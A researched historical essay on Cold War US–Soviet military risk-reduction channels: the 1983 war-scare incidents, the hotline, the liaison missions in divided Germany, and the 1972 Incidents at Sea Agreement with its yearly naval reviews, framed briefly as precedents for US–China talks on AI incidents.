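# Cold War US–Soviet military risk-reduction channels as precedents for dialogue on AI

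## Why enemies needed to talk: the danger of unintended war

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, the US and Soviet armed forces prepared to fight each other and also built ways to talk. Officers sent notice of missile tests, argued over near-collisions at sea and, near the end, explained to each other how they expected to fight. A risk-reduction channel is a standing arrangement through which rival governments or armed forces exchange warnings, notices or explanations to avoid a war neither intends. The first US–Soviet channel was set up in occupied Germany in 1947, a year after a similar arrangement between Britain and the Soviet Union. Most of the others came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

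When the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, setting off the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States had an advantage in long-range nuclear forces of between 7 to 1 and 20 to 1, by various estimates. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) interprets the Soviet move as an attempt to shore up deterrence, which American leaders took for an immediate threat. Both governments were well organized for war but badly equipped to stop a crisis that neither wanted, and they lost considerable time finding a confidential way to talk.

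Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict starts or grows through accident, misreading or unauthorized action rather than by decision. Deterrence offers limited protection against it. A threat of retaliation works on a rival who is considering an attack, but it may do harm when the rival wrongly believes it is already under attack.

### The autumn of 1983

US–Soviet relations had soured after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Early in 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program, and NATO was about to station new American missiles in Western Europe. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a visiting American diplomat that war might come through miscalculation if not through evil intent, the historian Simon Miles recounts in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Three alarms followed in the space of eleven weeks.

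On 1 September 1983, a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 bound from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people aboard. The airliner had flown far off its route and crossed Soviet territory twice. The pilot, Osipovich, later recalled that he saw two rows of windows and recognised a civilian Boeing, but thought that anyone could convert such a plane to military use. According to *In 1983, the Soviets Shot Down a Passenger Plane and Killed a US Congressman* (2026), he told his ground controllers that its navigation lights were flashing but not what type of plane it was, and they did not ask. The air base commander gave the order to fire as the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace.

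The two governments' exchanges afterwards went badly. Early that day, Washington time, a State Department official telephoned the Soviet embassy to ask whether the aircraft had made a forced landing. The reply, preserved in a Russian archival file, *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), described an unidentified intruder that had flown on toward the Sea of Japan and mentioned signs of a possible crash. A second statement added that warning shots had been fired. The Soviet government did not acknowledge until 6 September that an interceptor had "halted" the flight, and it then accused American intelligence of staging the incident. By that time Reagan had played a recording of the pilot's radio traffic on television.

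Soviet officials seem to have believed at least part of their own story. Miles quotes the head of KGB foreign intelligence privately telling Erich Mielke, the chief of the East German secret police, that they would not have fired had they known it was a passenger plane. The pilot did know, if his later account is right, but he did not report it. On the charge that the plane was spying, an in-house article of the US National Security Agency, published in The Intercept's *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017), describes an airliner that had simply strayed off course. Some of Reagan's advisers wanted to break off all contact. Secretary of State George Shultz resisted, and the State Department's *94. Editorial Note*, part of its official history, records that he kept his planned meeting with the Soviet foreign minister and continued the arms talks.

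The second alarm occurred entirely within the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The satellites were supposed to extend Soviet leaders' warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the probable cause was sunlight that high clouds reflected into the infrared sensors, which registered it as hot rocket exhaust. This could happen because the sun, the satellite and the missile fields in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles and treated the alarm as false.

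Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role. Several higher command posts would also have had to judge the alarm, and Miles points out that the General Staff accepted Petrov's view straightaway. Specialists disagree on whether Soviet commanders would have fired on a warning or waited for the first explosions. A CIA report obtained by the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, attributes a launch-on-warning doctrine to them. Either way, a machine produced convincing evidence of an attack, and one man set it aside because he guessed correctly how Americans would behave.

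The third case, Able Archer 83, is the most contested. It was a yearly NATO command-post exercise, held from 2 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters exchanged messages but few troops moved. The staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to a British intelligence report from the following March, the 1983 exercise introduced new procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and a simulated rise through the alert levels before the main exercise began. American signals intelligence indicated that a Soviet air army in central Europe responded with an alert that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then a US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, did not push for a matching American alert. In a 1989 memorandum, written shortly before he retired, he asked what might have happened if the Americans had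 begun one.

A White House advisory board took up his question in 1990. After more than 75 interviews, it concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Miles, working from Eastern European and Soviet archives, rejects the idea that war was near. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence knew the script of the exercise and described it as a rehearsal. The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic business. The Soviet-led alliance lifted its alert on 9 November, by his account the same day the exercise moved to nuclear use. It would have been unlikely to do so if it feared the exercise was cover for an attack. The computerized Soviet project for detecting a surprise attack, which many histories treat as central, was still in development and had no final list of indicators until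 1986.

The documents against Miles's view are harder to dismiss than his title suggests. The National Security Archive (2018) published Politburo-level warnings about the autumn exercises, and a confidential Soviet General Staff article of February 1984 said that NATO's maneuvers had become hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. These documents and Miles's evidence mostly concern different people, though. Miles is persuasive that the top leadership did not expect an attack that week, but Soviet air units still went on alert. He explains the alert as a show of readiness, while two senior CIA officials called it "a worrisome episode". If American forces had gone on alert in response, they would have faced those units whatever the Politburo was discussing.

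The events of autumn 1983 had political effects even if the danger was smaller than is often claimed. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them no one in Washington intended one, and that he wanted help in "setting up some channels". In 1984 a Senate resolution urged talks with Moscow on joint centers for preventing accidental war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the resolution to the same crises.

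### Limiting weapons and making behavior readable

None of the three alarms depended on how many weapons either side owned. Arms control agreements limit weapons, such as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which capped the tanks, artillery and combat aircraft of each alliance. Confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary, make military activity easier for a rival to interpret without limiting the number of weapons. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to announce large exercises in advance. In 1986 they also required hosts to invite observers and accept inspections, but still allowed the exercises to go ahead.

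Sokov and colleagues argue that governments find such measures easier to negotiate because they change only some standard procedures and leave research, procurement and force posture alone. Consistent with this, the first US–Soviet measures came before the first treaty limiting strategic weapons. In the Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021), Emma Ashford bases the case for these measures on the security dilemma, in which weapons that one state buys for defense look threatening to its neighbor, which then arms too. Sharing information can ease that cycle, but it cannot stop a state that has decided to attack, as Ashford concedes, and the weaker party may fear that openness will reveal its vulnerabilities.

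### The first two agreements

The hotline was the first direct result of the Cuban crisis. Under a memorandum of 20 June 1963, the two governments set up terminals in Washington and Moscow, joined by a telegraph cable through Europe with a radio backup through Tangier. The line, which carried only text, opened that August, and the leaders first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Engineers later added satellite circuits (in service from 1978), fax (1986) and, after 2007, a fiber-optic link for e-mail and chat. But a channel is useful only if both sides answer, and for several months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian defense ministry refused calls from the Pentagon on their separate military line.

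The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 dealt with events that might set off a crisis before leaders had anything to discuss. Each government promised to maintain whatever safeguards it thought necessary against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other at once if an unexplained nuclear incident or unidentified objects on its warning systems created a risk of nuclear war, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would pass beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement is still in force. The events of 1983 exposed its gaps, since it covered neither a headquarters exercise such as Able Archer nor a lost airliner. American negotiators cared most about practical provisions like these, while Soviet negotiators tended to want agreement on general principles first. A vaguer 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war was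 closer to the Soviet approach, and Sokov and colleagues suggest that the Americans accepted such texts in exchange for the practical ones.

### Five jobs for a channel

Sokov and colleagues divide the Cold War network into four parts: missile-launch agreements, measures for Europe, communication links and rules for the high seas. Grouping the channels by what they do for the people who use them gives five categories, and the later cases fall into them as follows.

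| Job | What it provides | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' emergency contact | A way to reach the other side's decision-makers during a crisis | The 1963 hotline; the meetings of military chiefs and defense ministers, 1987–1991, which made the people at the top known to each other |
| Routine notification | Messages in an agreed format about planned or past activity, such as a missile launch | The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in 1987 |
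| Rules for close encounters | Agreed conduct and signals for forces that meet | The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972; the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989 |
| Explanation of doctrine | An account of how each side expects to use its forces, and why | The Vienna seminars, from 1990; also the chiefs' meetings |
| Physical presence with the other army | Accredited officers who can look for themselves | The liaison missions in Germany, 1946–1990 |

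These channels do different jobs and cannot replace one another. During Able Archer, the Soviets needed notification of the exercise and some explanation of why NATO had changed its procedures. Officers on the spot might also have reported whether real units were moving. A call between heads of government would have come late, if at all, since neither might have known there was a reason to call. The 1989 agreement would not have protected flight 007, because its provisions on unintended border crossings cover only military personnel and equipment. No channel could have done much about Petrov's false alarm. The 1971 agreement already provided for a message in such a case, but an officer with minutes to decide could hardly wait for the reply.

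These arrangements are attracting new interest because the United States and China are setting up contacts on artificial intelligence, including a line, agreed in September 2026, for reporting serious AI incidents. The two countries have little shared experience of such contacts. China stayed out of the Cold War's risk-reduction talks and has taken only a small part in similar arrangements since. Sokov and colleagues find that Chinese diplomacy shares the old Soviet preference for settling general principles before technical measures.

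## The military liaison missions in divided Germany, 1946–1990

The oldest of the channels let each side's officers travel among the other side's troops. In 1945 the victorious powers divided Germany into four occupation zones, and their commanders needed a way to deal with one another across the boundaries. General Robertson for Britain and Marshal Zhukov for the Soviet Union agreed in principle in February 1946 to exchange military missions, as a British official told the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee in *Exchange of Missions Between British and Russian Zones in Germany*. The Robertson–Malinin Agreement took effect that September. The American and French commands signed their own agreements with the Soviet command in April 1947.

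Each agreement was reciprocal, so the Soviet Union could send as many people into a Western power's zone as that power sent into the Soviet zone, which later became East Germany. The British had 31 passes, the French 18 and the Americans 14, for a total of 63 accredited Westerners, according to von Kostka in *Licence to spy*. He writes that the missions were conceived as a kind of military diplomacy but drifted toward intelligence as the Cold War began. The British were considering an intelligence role before their mission even existed. The Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee was discussing a proposal that the mission's staff of ten or more should include four fairly senior intelligence officers, if possible Russian speakers.

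The American agreement, named after Generals Huebner and Malinin, is barely three pages long. It accompanies Clarke's *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief* (1962), a record that the commander of the US Army in Europe sent to the CIA. The missions' stated task was to maintain liaison between the two commanders and their staffs. The agreement placed the Soviet mission near Frankfurt and the American one at Potsdam, just outside Berlin. Members carried identical passes in both languages and could travel "without escort or supervision" anywhere except places where military units were based. To visit a headquarters, a unit or a factory, they had to apply, and the host had to respond within 72 hours. Each mission had its own radio station and couriers with diplomatic immunity, and its buildings were extraterritorial. The agreement had no expiry date and did not cover photography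 or what should happen when a soldier stopped a mission car.

Soviet commanders later broadened the exception for military sites by issuing maps of permanently closed areas, and they closed others temporarily during maneuvers. By October 1985 the permanent areas covered 40 percent of East Germany, according to Kolt's *Review of MLM Situation for Discussion with SECDEF* (1985), a memorandum to the director of the CIA. The Western powers responded by designating closed areas of their own.

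### A patrol, and how it could go wrong

An American patrol, or tour, usually consisted of an officer and a driver, while British teams had three members. Both wore uniforms, carried cameras but no weapons, and drove cars with distinctive mission plates. The American mission kept its offices and support staff in West Berlin, so all 14 of its passes could go to people who crossed into East Germany. About 50 others supported them, according to the U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission ends October 3, 1990*. Intelligence agencies told the tours what to look for, and by the 1980s the top priority was new or modified equipment.

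The tour set out from Potsdam and could last for days. British crews cooked for themselves, slept in or beside the car, and had no contact with their headquarters. They watched railway sidings, convoys, river crossings and the edges of training areas. They also searched through rubbish. British officers recovered sensitive notes that Soviet conscripts, short of supplies, had used as toilet paper, according to *BRIXMIS and the Secret Cold War* (Alexander, 2026), a CIA officer's review of Andrew Long's history of the British mission.

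The Stasi, the East German secret police, followed many of the tours by car, but the crews often shook them off. Soldiers put up signs barring the missions from entering, and British crews ignored them or treated them as a hint about where to look. If troops or police boxed a car in, the officer asked for the local Soviet commandant and refused to deal with East Germans, whose state the Western powers did not recognize in the early decades. The crew was usually detained for some hours, and a complaint followed. The Soviet External Relations Branch, which issued the passes, handled complaints from both sides, and serious ones went up to the chiefs of staff or the commanders.

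According to the U.S. Military Liaison Mission's *1982 History of the United States Liaison Mission*, the mission sent out 586 tours that year, which covered about 641,000 kilometers, or some 1,100 kilometers each. Soviet or East German forces detained eight of them. Two cases were serious. In one, soldiers got into the car, mistreated the crew and took their equipment. In the other, a Soviet officer was seriously injured while trying to trap a tour. The Soviet command expelled three Americans as a result. Even so, the touring officers did not think the "rules of engagement" had changed much.

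Those rules were mostly unwritten. Soviet headquarters could enlarge the closed areas, order more surveillance, refuse to accept replacement pass holders, protest, or expel mission members. It could also set specific limits, as in 1982, when it made clear that tours should stay away from the rail sidings at Satzkorn during military activity and that it would not tolerate repeated use of long-range observation points overlooking closed areas. The American mission recorded these as minor adjustments. Both sides evidently accepted occasional, discreet observation, since Soviet officers were objecting to excess.

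The missions' work was dangerous. In *Getting Clobbered*, Brewer Thompson of the US National Archives counts more than twenty serious incidents involving Americans between 1975 and 1987, including deliberate rammings, assaults and shootings. In 1973 a bullet went through a driver's boot and narrowly missed the foot. In 1984 East German troops rammed a French car and killed Philippe Mariotti, a member of the French mission.

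### What the watching was good for

The American mission described liaison as its primary task and intelligence as a second, confidential one in its 1982 history. Its activity that year suggests the opposite order. The mission conducted 586 tours, while its chief or a representative met Soviet staff officers seven times, though the two sides also had contact at social events and on the road.

Every tour checked whether Soviet and East German forces looked ready to attack, which bears directly on the risk of unintended war. Tours usually found that they did not, but the mission's officers wrote that such negative findings were valuable only briefly and needed constant renewal. That was one reason to keep ground tours in the country at all times. Being admitted was itself some evidence that no attack was coming, since a sudden closure of East Germany would have been a warning.

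Twice a year, the Soviet army flew home conscripts who had finished their service and brought in new ones. The air traffic alone might have looked like reinforcement. Mission officers on the ground confirmed that experienced soldiers were leaving as recruits arrived, that the training areas were empty and that nobody had occupied the likely assembly areas for an offensive. In 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the American mission ran tours specifically to find out whether Soviet forces in Germany were preparing to move against Poland. In July 1982, the three Western missions followed a large Warsaw Pact exercise from the early movement of headquarters units to the last train carrying Polish troops home on 26 July.

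US Army historian Stewart (2022) concludes in *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions* that the missions "unwittingly" worked as confidence-building measures, because they gave every government reasonable comfort that the others were not about to attack. She adds that the discarded documents led to a lower estimate of Soviet readiness. This seems right for the Western side, with some reservations. Tours could see tanks and trains but not the messages between headquarters, so Soviet patrols in West Germany could have learned little about Able Archer 83 except that few troops were moving. American tours also prepared for war by surveying routes, terrain and obstacles for US corps and divisions that might have to fight in East Germany.

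For reassuring reports to reduce risk, policymakers also have to use them. *Uniform Intelligence* (Ofner 2024), a doctoral dissertation on the American mission, finds that the mission's reports consistently showed the Soviets to be less willing and able to expand than Americans feared. Ofner argues that Washington made too little use of these reports because they were not politically useful.

### The commanders meet at Potsdam, 1962

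The missions' liaison work mattered most when something had gone wrong. In early 1962, less than a year after the Berlin Wall went up, gunfire seriously wounded a member of the British mission near the inner German border, and an East German policeman shot at an American mission car near Gotha. The Americans confined the Soviet mission in Frankfurt and put a guard around it, and the Soviet command did the same to the American house in Potsdam. On 5 April, the fifteenth anniversary of the agreement, General Bruce Clarke crossed into Potsdam to see Marshal Ivan Konev, the commander of Soviet forces in Germany.

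Clarke wanted an assurance that nobody would shoot at his officers again. He counted about sixty incidents involving the American mission in two and a half years, including five or six with shots fired, compared with twenty involving the Soviet mission. Konev said that he knew of only the latest incident, that his letter of regret already contained the assurance, and that East German police answered to East German law. Clarke replied that he had no contact with the East German government and had to deal with Konev. Neither could concede who was responsible for the police, because the question touched on whether East Germany was a sovereign state.

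They got around it by returning to the 1947 agreement. Konev asked for a copy, read it and called it "a well written document". After a recess, during which he consulted someone by telephone, the two men announced that the missions would resume normal work on that basis. The Soviet guards left within ten minutes, and the Americans promised to remove theirs within half an hour. One of Clarke's generals had asked, "Does this mean they will not shoot?" Konev answered that he had said everything on that subject.

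Konev also used the meeting to warn Clarke about a possible provocation. Before lunch he sent most of the staff out of the room and told Clarke he had unconfirmed reports that American forces planned to display missiles at a parade in West Berlin in May. He said this would raise tensions unnecessarily while the foreign ministers were negotiating. Clarke had no authority over the parade but promised to inform his government, and four days later he sent the director of the CIA the full record of the conversation. The dispute about patrol cars had thus given Konev a chance to raise the matter privately while the plan could still be changed.

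### The killing of Major Nicholson

On 24 March 1985, thirteen days after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader, Arthur Nicholson and his driver, Staff Sergeant Jessie Schatz, visited a Soviet tank range near Ludwigslust. Nicholson had previously been on a team that climbed into a Soviet tank and photographed its interior. American tours had been to this range many times, and Colonel Roland Lajoie, the chief of the mission, told Military Times in *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015) that the visit "should have been a milk run". When Nicholson left the car to photograph equipment in a storage building, a Soviet sentry opened fire and killed him with a shot to the chest. According to Lajoie, as reported by Arms Control Wonk (2011), the sentry then stopped Schatz from giving first aid.

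Nicholson was a major when he died, as the US Army's account by Quinn (2013), *Major Arthur D. Nicholson, Jr. Becomes Last Cold War Casualty*, confirms. The army promoted him to lieutenant colonel after his death, which is why some later accounts, including The Moscow Times' *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again*, give him that rank.

The governments disagreed about almost everything else. The Soviet news agency Tass reported that the sentry had caught Nicholson photographing through a window in a restricted area, challenged him in Russian and German, and fired a warning shot. Richard Burt of the State Department said there had been no warning (Stars and Stripes, 1985). By the American account, the first shots went toward the car where Schatz was sitting.

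American officials soon conceded part of the Soviet version. They told the Los Angeles Times that Nicholson had been taking pictures and that the area had been closed until 20 February (*U.S. Concedes Officer Took Military Photos*, 1985), but maintained that the Soviet command had lifted the restriction in writing. One official, quoted in *The Silent War Claims a Casualty*, said that the agreement prohibited photography although both sides routinely carried cameras. The 1947 text contains no such prohibition. Even if Nicholson had strayed into a closed area, the established response was to detain the crew and protest, and the US government called the killing a murder.

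The commanders in Germany, Generals Glenn Otis and Mikhail Zaitsev, met in Potsdam on 12 April to prevent a repetition. Zaitsev expressed regret in private. When Washington made this public, the Soviet government reacted furiously and accused the Americans of causing the death. The two sides then openly disputed what the generals had agreed.

A second incident, in July, went very differently. A Soviet truck left its convoy, chased Lajoie's car at high speed and rammed it, bruising the colonel's cheekbone. Cobb's *Letter of Protest*, a White House memorandum written that month and published in 2012, describes what followed. Two days after the collision, Lajoie's deputy protested orally, and the Soviet officers agreed to investigate. Within three more days they reported that their troops were "completely at fault", though not deliberately, and that they would punish those responsible. The senior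 Soviet officer sent Lajoie his condolences. The Soviet officers offered no formal apology and insisted that the discussions stay private.

Experienced American officials could not recall the Soviets ever being so forthcoming. This time the trouble was in Washington. The Pentagon was slow to tell the White House what it knew, and someone leaked an American general's message to the press. Cobb suspected a deliberate attempt to affect relations with Moscow. Local officers could settle an incident involving an injury quickly as long as neither government had to take a public position on it.

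The talks on rules of behavior lasted about a year. CIA director William Casey considered three Soviet demands unacceptable, including one that mission members scrupulously obey every order from a sentry. He also advised the defense secretary against holding out for an apology and compensation that he thought Moscow would never give. British and French officials distrusted the talks and did not intend to endorse the result. Kolt, the senior intelligence officer for Europe, shared their low opinion of the talks. He argued that a document would matter less than the orders Soviet soldiers received and the penalty the West imposed when they broke the norms. He believed the Soviets had gradually increased their use of force between the late 1970s and 1984.

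The understanding announced in April 1986 did address those orders. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that the Soviet command would instruct all its personnel on the status of mission members, and that its sentries would not use deadly force against any they had properly identified. This answered the question Konev had brushed aside twenty-four years earlier. Compliance was imperfect. A shooting injured another American driver on 17 September 1987, and this time the Soviets apologized outright. Defense ministers later discussed the use of force against mission members as well.

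### Why neither side closed the missions

Many veterans say the missions survived because both sides used them to spy and gained too much from their own patrols to stop. "We were spying. They knew it and we knew they knew it," the British veteran Dave Butler told Forces News. The gains are well documented on the Western side. Stewart calls the American mission the primary source of most US technical intelligence on Soviet equipment. The British mission made more than 300,000 photographic prints in 1984, according to the Military Intelligence Museum.

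There is less evidence about Soviet motives, and Alexander faults Long's book for making little use of Soviet and East German records. The best evidence is how Soviet commanders behaved when their own mission lost access. In 1962, Konev's first proposal was that both sides withdraw their guards. According to Kolt, the Soviets in 1985 were "smarting" from the closed areas the West had imposed in retaliation for theirs, and wanted a mutual reduction. The plan under discussion would have cut the Soviet closed areas to 25–30 percent of East Germany, with both sides' new maps taking effect simultaneously. Only months after Nicholson's death, all four governments wanted the missions to continue.

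Reciprocity is hard to treat as a rival explanation to shared benefit, because restricting the Soviet mission could only put pressure on Moscow if Moscow valued the mission. But reciprocity does help explain how the arrangement recovered after violence, which shared benefit alone does not. Each commander could impose measured penalties on the other's patrols and lift those penalties just as quickly.

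The legal basis mattered too, though it did not protect Nicholson. The agreements required mutual consent for any change and had no end date, so nobody had to defend them at a renewal. They also rested on the occupation of Germany, which let Soviet and American generals deal directly while their governments disagreed about East Germany's status. Konev told Clarke that he hoped a German settlement would make the agreement obsolete but that "now we hold to this document".

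The closure of the missions suggests that spying alone had not sustained them. They closed on 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification took effect. Hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers were still in Germany, so the West still had an intelligence reason to keep the missions until those troops left. A small British team continued to collect intelligence covertly for about three more years, without the protection that the passes had given. But once Germany was a single sovereign state, there were no occupation zones for the commanders to open to each other.

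## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its yearly naval reviews

An occupation agreement regulated contact for the liaison missions in Germany, but none applied at sea. Any warship may sail the high seas, and US and Soviet ships often had orders to watch each other.

In the 1950s most confrontations happened in the air, because American aircraft flew along Soviet territory, and sometimes into it, to detect radars. Soviet strategists at the time thought nuclear weapons had made naval power irrelevant, according to Air University's review of a history by David Winkler, the main chronicler of these encounters. After the Cuban missile crisis, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov built up a much larger Soviet fleet, and the Vietnam War brought American ships closer to it. Winkler attributes the collisions and unsafe flybys that followed to these developments, according to the historian Richard Moss, writing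 for the U.S. Naval Institute.

FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* and its companion page describe how, by the late 1960s, US and Soviet aircraft were passing close to one another, ships were bumping, and both were making threatening moves. Mock attacks were dangerous because the targeted crew could not be sure they were mock. A captain who saw a bomber approaching at low level had very little time to decide whether to shoot.

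The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet government accepted in November 1970. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that serious collisions involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971 made it plain that something had to be done. Naval staffs settled the text in just two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972.

The first session went well partly because the Soviets agreed to postpone topics the Americans had no authority to discuss, chiefly encounters between aircraft. John Warner, the Under Secretary of the Navy and head of the American delegation, warned President Nixon that Moscow would want some concession on this before it approved anything. A White House memorandum, Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), favored going ahead but asked for a study first, to ensure that a second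 round would protect American "operational and intelligence interests". Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972 at the Moscow summit, where the first treaties on strategic weapons overshadowed it.

### The rules

The agreement builds on the rules of the road, the international regulations for avoiding collisions at sea. It adds rules for situations in which warships had been ignoring those regulations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the added rules by theme. Ships must stay well clear of one another, and they must not hinder the other side's formations or obstruct ships that are taking on supplies or launching or landing aircraft. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its planes land, so a destroyer that cut across its bow could force the carrier's captain to choose between risking a collision and leaving pilots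 in the air short of fuel.

The agreement allows surveillance, so neither navy had to give up gathering intelligence to sign it. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.

Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They also may not launch objects toward those ships or shine lights on their bridges, which can blind the watch at night. Aircraft commanders must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side, and may not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

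Under other rules, ships use signals to announce what they are doing. These signals come from the international code and from a special table that the two navies share, which includes a signal for towing survey equipment. The U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea Including Dangerous Military Activities* (2021) reissued that table in April 2021. Each side also broadcasts a warning to mariners at least three to five days before planned activities that could endanger others. A protocol of May 1973 extended the agreement to nonmilitary ships.

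### What the negotiators left out

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to specify, in fixed distances, how close ships and aircraft could come. The U.S. Navy refused and insisted on general standards of conduct. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the issue. The agreement set up a committee to study whether fixed distances were workable and required it to meet within six months. The two navies still have not agreed on fixed distances. In 2016, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet complained that the agreement specifies no distance of approach.

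American concern for intelligence probably explains part of the refusal, since a crew in 1972 had to get close to see or photograph much. Moss argues that this reason has weakened because modern sensors work from far away. Radar and satellite navigation also make distances easy to measure. He points out that US commanders must defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent, and a fixed minimum distance would help them judge when a fast, low pass has become a threat. The drawback is that pilots would also know exactly how close they may fly.

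The agreement also leaves out submerged submarines, except for a provision requiring a signal to warn nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. This is probably because nearly every other rule depends on two crews seeing or hailing each other, and a submarine that announced itself would lose the concealment it depends on. The agreement therefore does not address the real danger of collisions between submarines trailing each other.

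The agreement also does not apply inside territorial waters. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped American warships crossing Soviet waters in the Black Sea. The two governments then had to negotiate a separate statement on the right of innocent passage, which allows ships to cross a coastal state's waters if they do not threaten it.

### How a complaint travels

The agreement requires the two navies to exchange information directly about collisions and other incidents. The U.S. Navy passes its complaints to the Soviet (now Russian) naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet (now Russian) navy passes its own to the American naval attaché in Moscow. Unresolved complaints go to an annual meeting, which the two countries take turns hosting.

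The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), a message to the fleet, shows how the American side prepares for the yearly review. Crews photograph and film their encounters with Russian ships and aircraft. Regional commands then check each encounter against the agreement and have 15 days to report a violation. If they are unsure whether an encounter was a violation, they must still report it, so that naval headquarters can decide what to raise at the meeting.

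Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that he told his officers not to posture or act as if they were trying to find anything out. "Admit to yourselves that the Russians could be right," he said. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, on an impulse he could never explain, that his people had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and then told everyone how honest Weinel was.

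The public heard little about the reviews, so an officer who conceded a point in one was unlikely to see it reported in the press. Even in recent years the navies have announced the reviews in a few lines. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) gives the date, the city and the general subject, which was air intercepts and encounters between ships.

### Afghanistan and flight 007

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested whether the reviews could continue when relations collapsed. In the spring of 1980 the U.S. Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed that month. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché, and the head of the Navy considered postponing the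 review, due in Moscow on 12 May. The Pentagon's civilian policy office had already considered delaying it or moving it to Vienna.

A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked the Americans out of postponing the review, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). He argued that a postponement might let the Soviets claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had some to raise. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule.

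The Americans showed their disapproval by cutting back the social program instead. They declined lavish outings, and their Soviet hosts, rather hurt, repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The talks themselves stayed cordial through 1983.

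After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 that September, Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The American delegate Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the agreed procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "cut it out" and said the Soviets did. The two governments were still trading public accusations over the airliner. At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what their ships had done and eager to restore confidence.

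### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the agreement's first decade but gives no yearly totals. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, likewise credit the agreement with reducing the number and severity of confrontations. Both judgments are plausible, but a drop in incidents alone would be weak evidence that the agreement worked, because it came into force during a thaw in relations and as the United States was leaving Vietnam. Either change could have reduced dangerous encounters.

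Counts also depend on what crews report. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting violations. It said that an encounter its crews had rated safe and professional might still break the agreement, and that a simulated attack from beyond visual range might produce no pictures. A single ship can also distort a year's figures, as the *Harlan County* did in 1980.

Cases where a complaint changed behavior are better evidence. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman, who was building up the fleet to fight the Soviet one, told reporters that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters joined up on their bombers, and the U.S. Navy changed its procedures. Lehman volunteered that the Navy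 had made this change, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe.

### Why it worked, and the objections

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the best-known explanation in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985). He stressed that both navies had an interest in avoiding collisions, that the agreement did not restrict their fleet sizes or main missions, and that professional officers ran it away from publicity. The episodes of 1980 and 1983 fit this explanation well, since officers who had to take their own ships back to sea kept talking when the two governments had little else to talk about.

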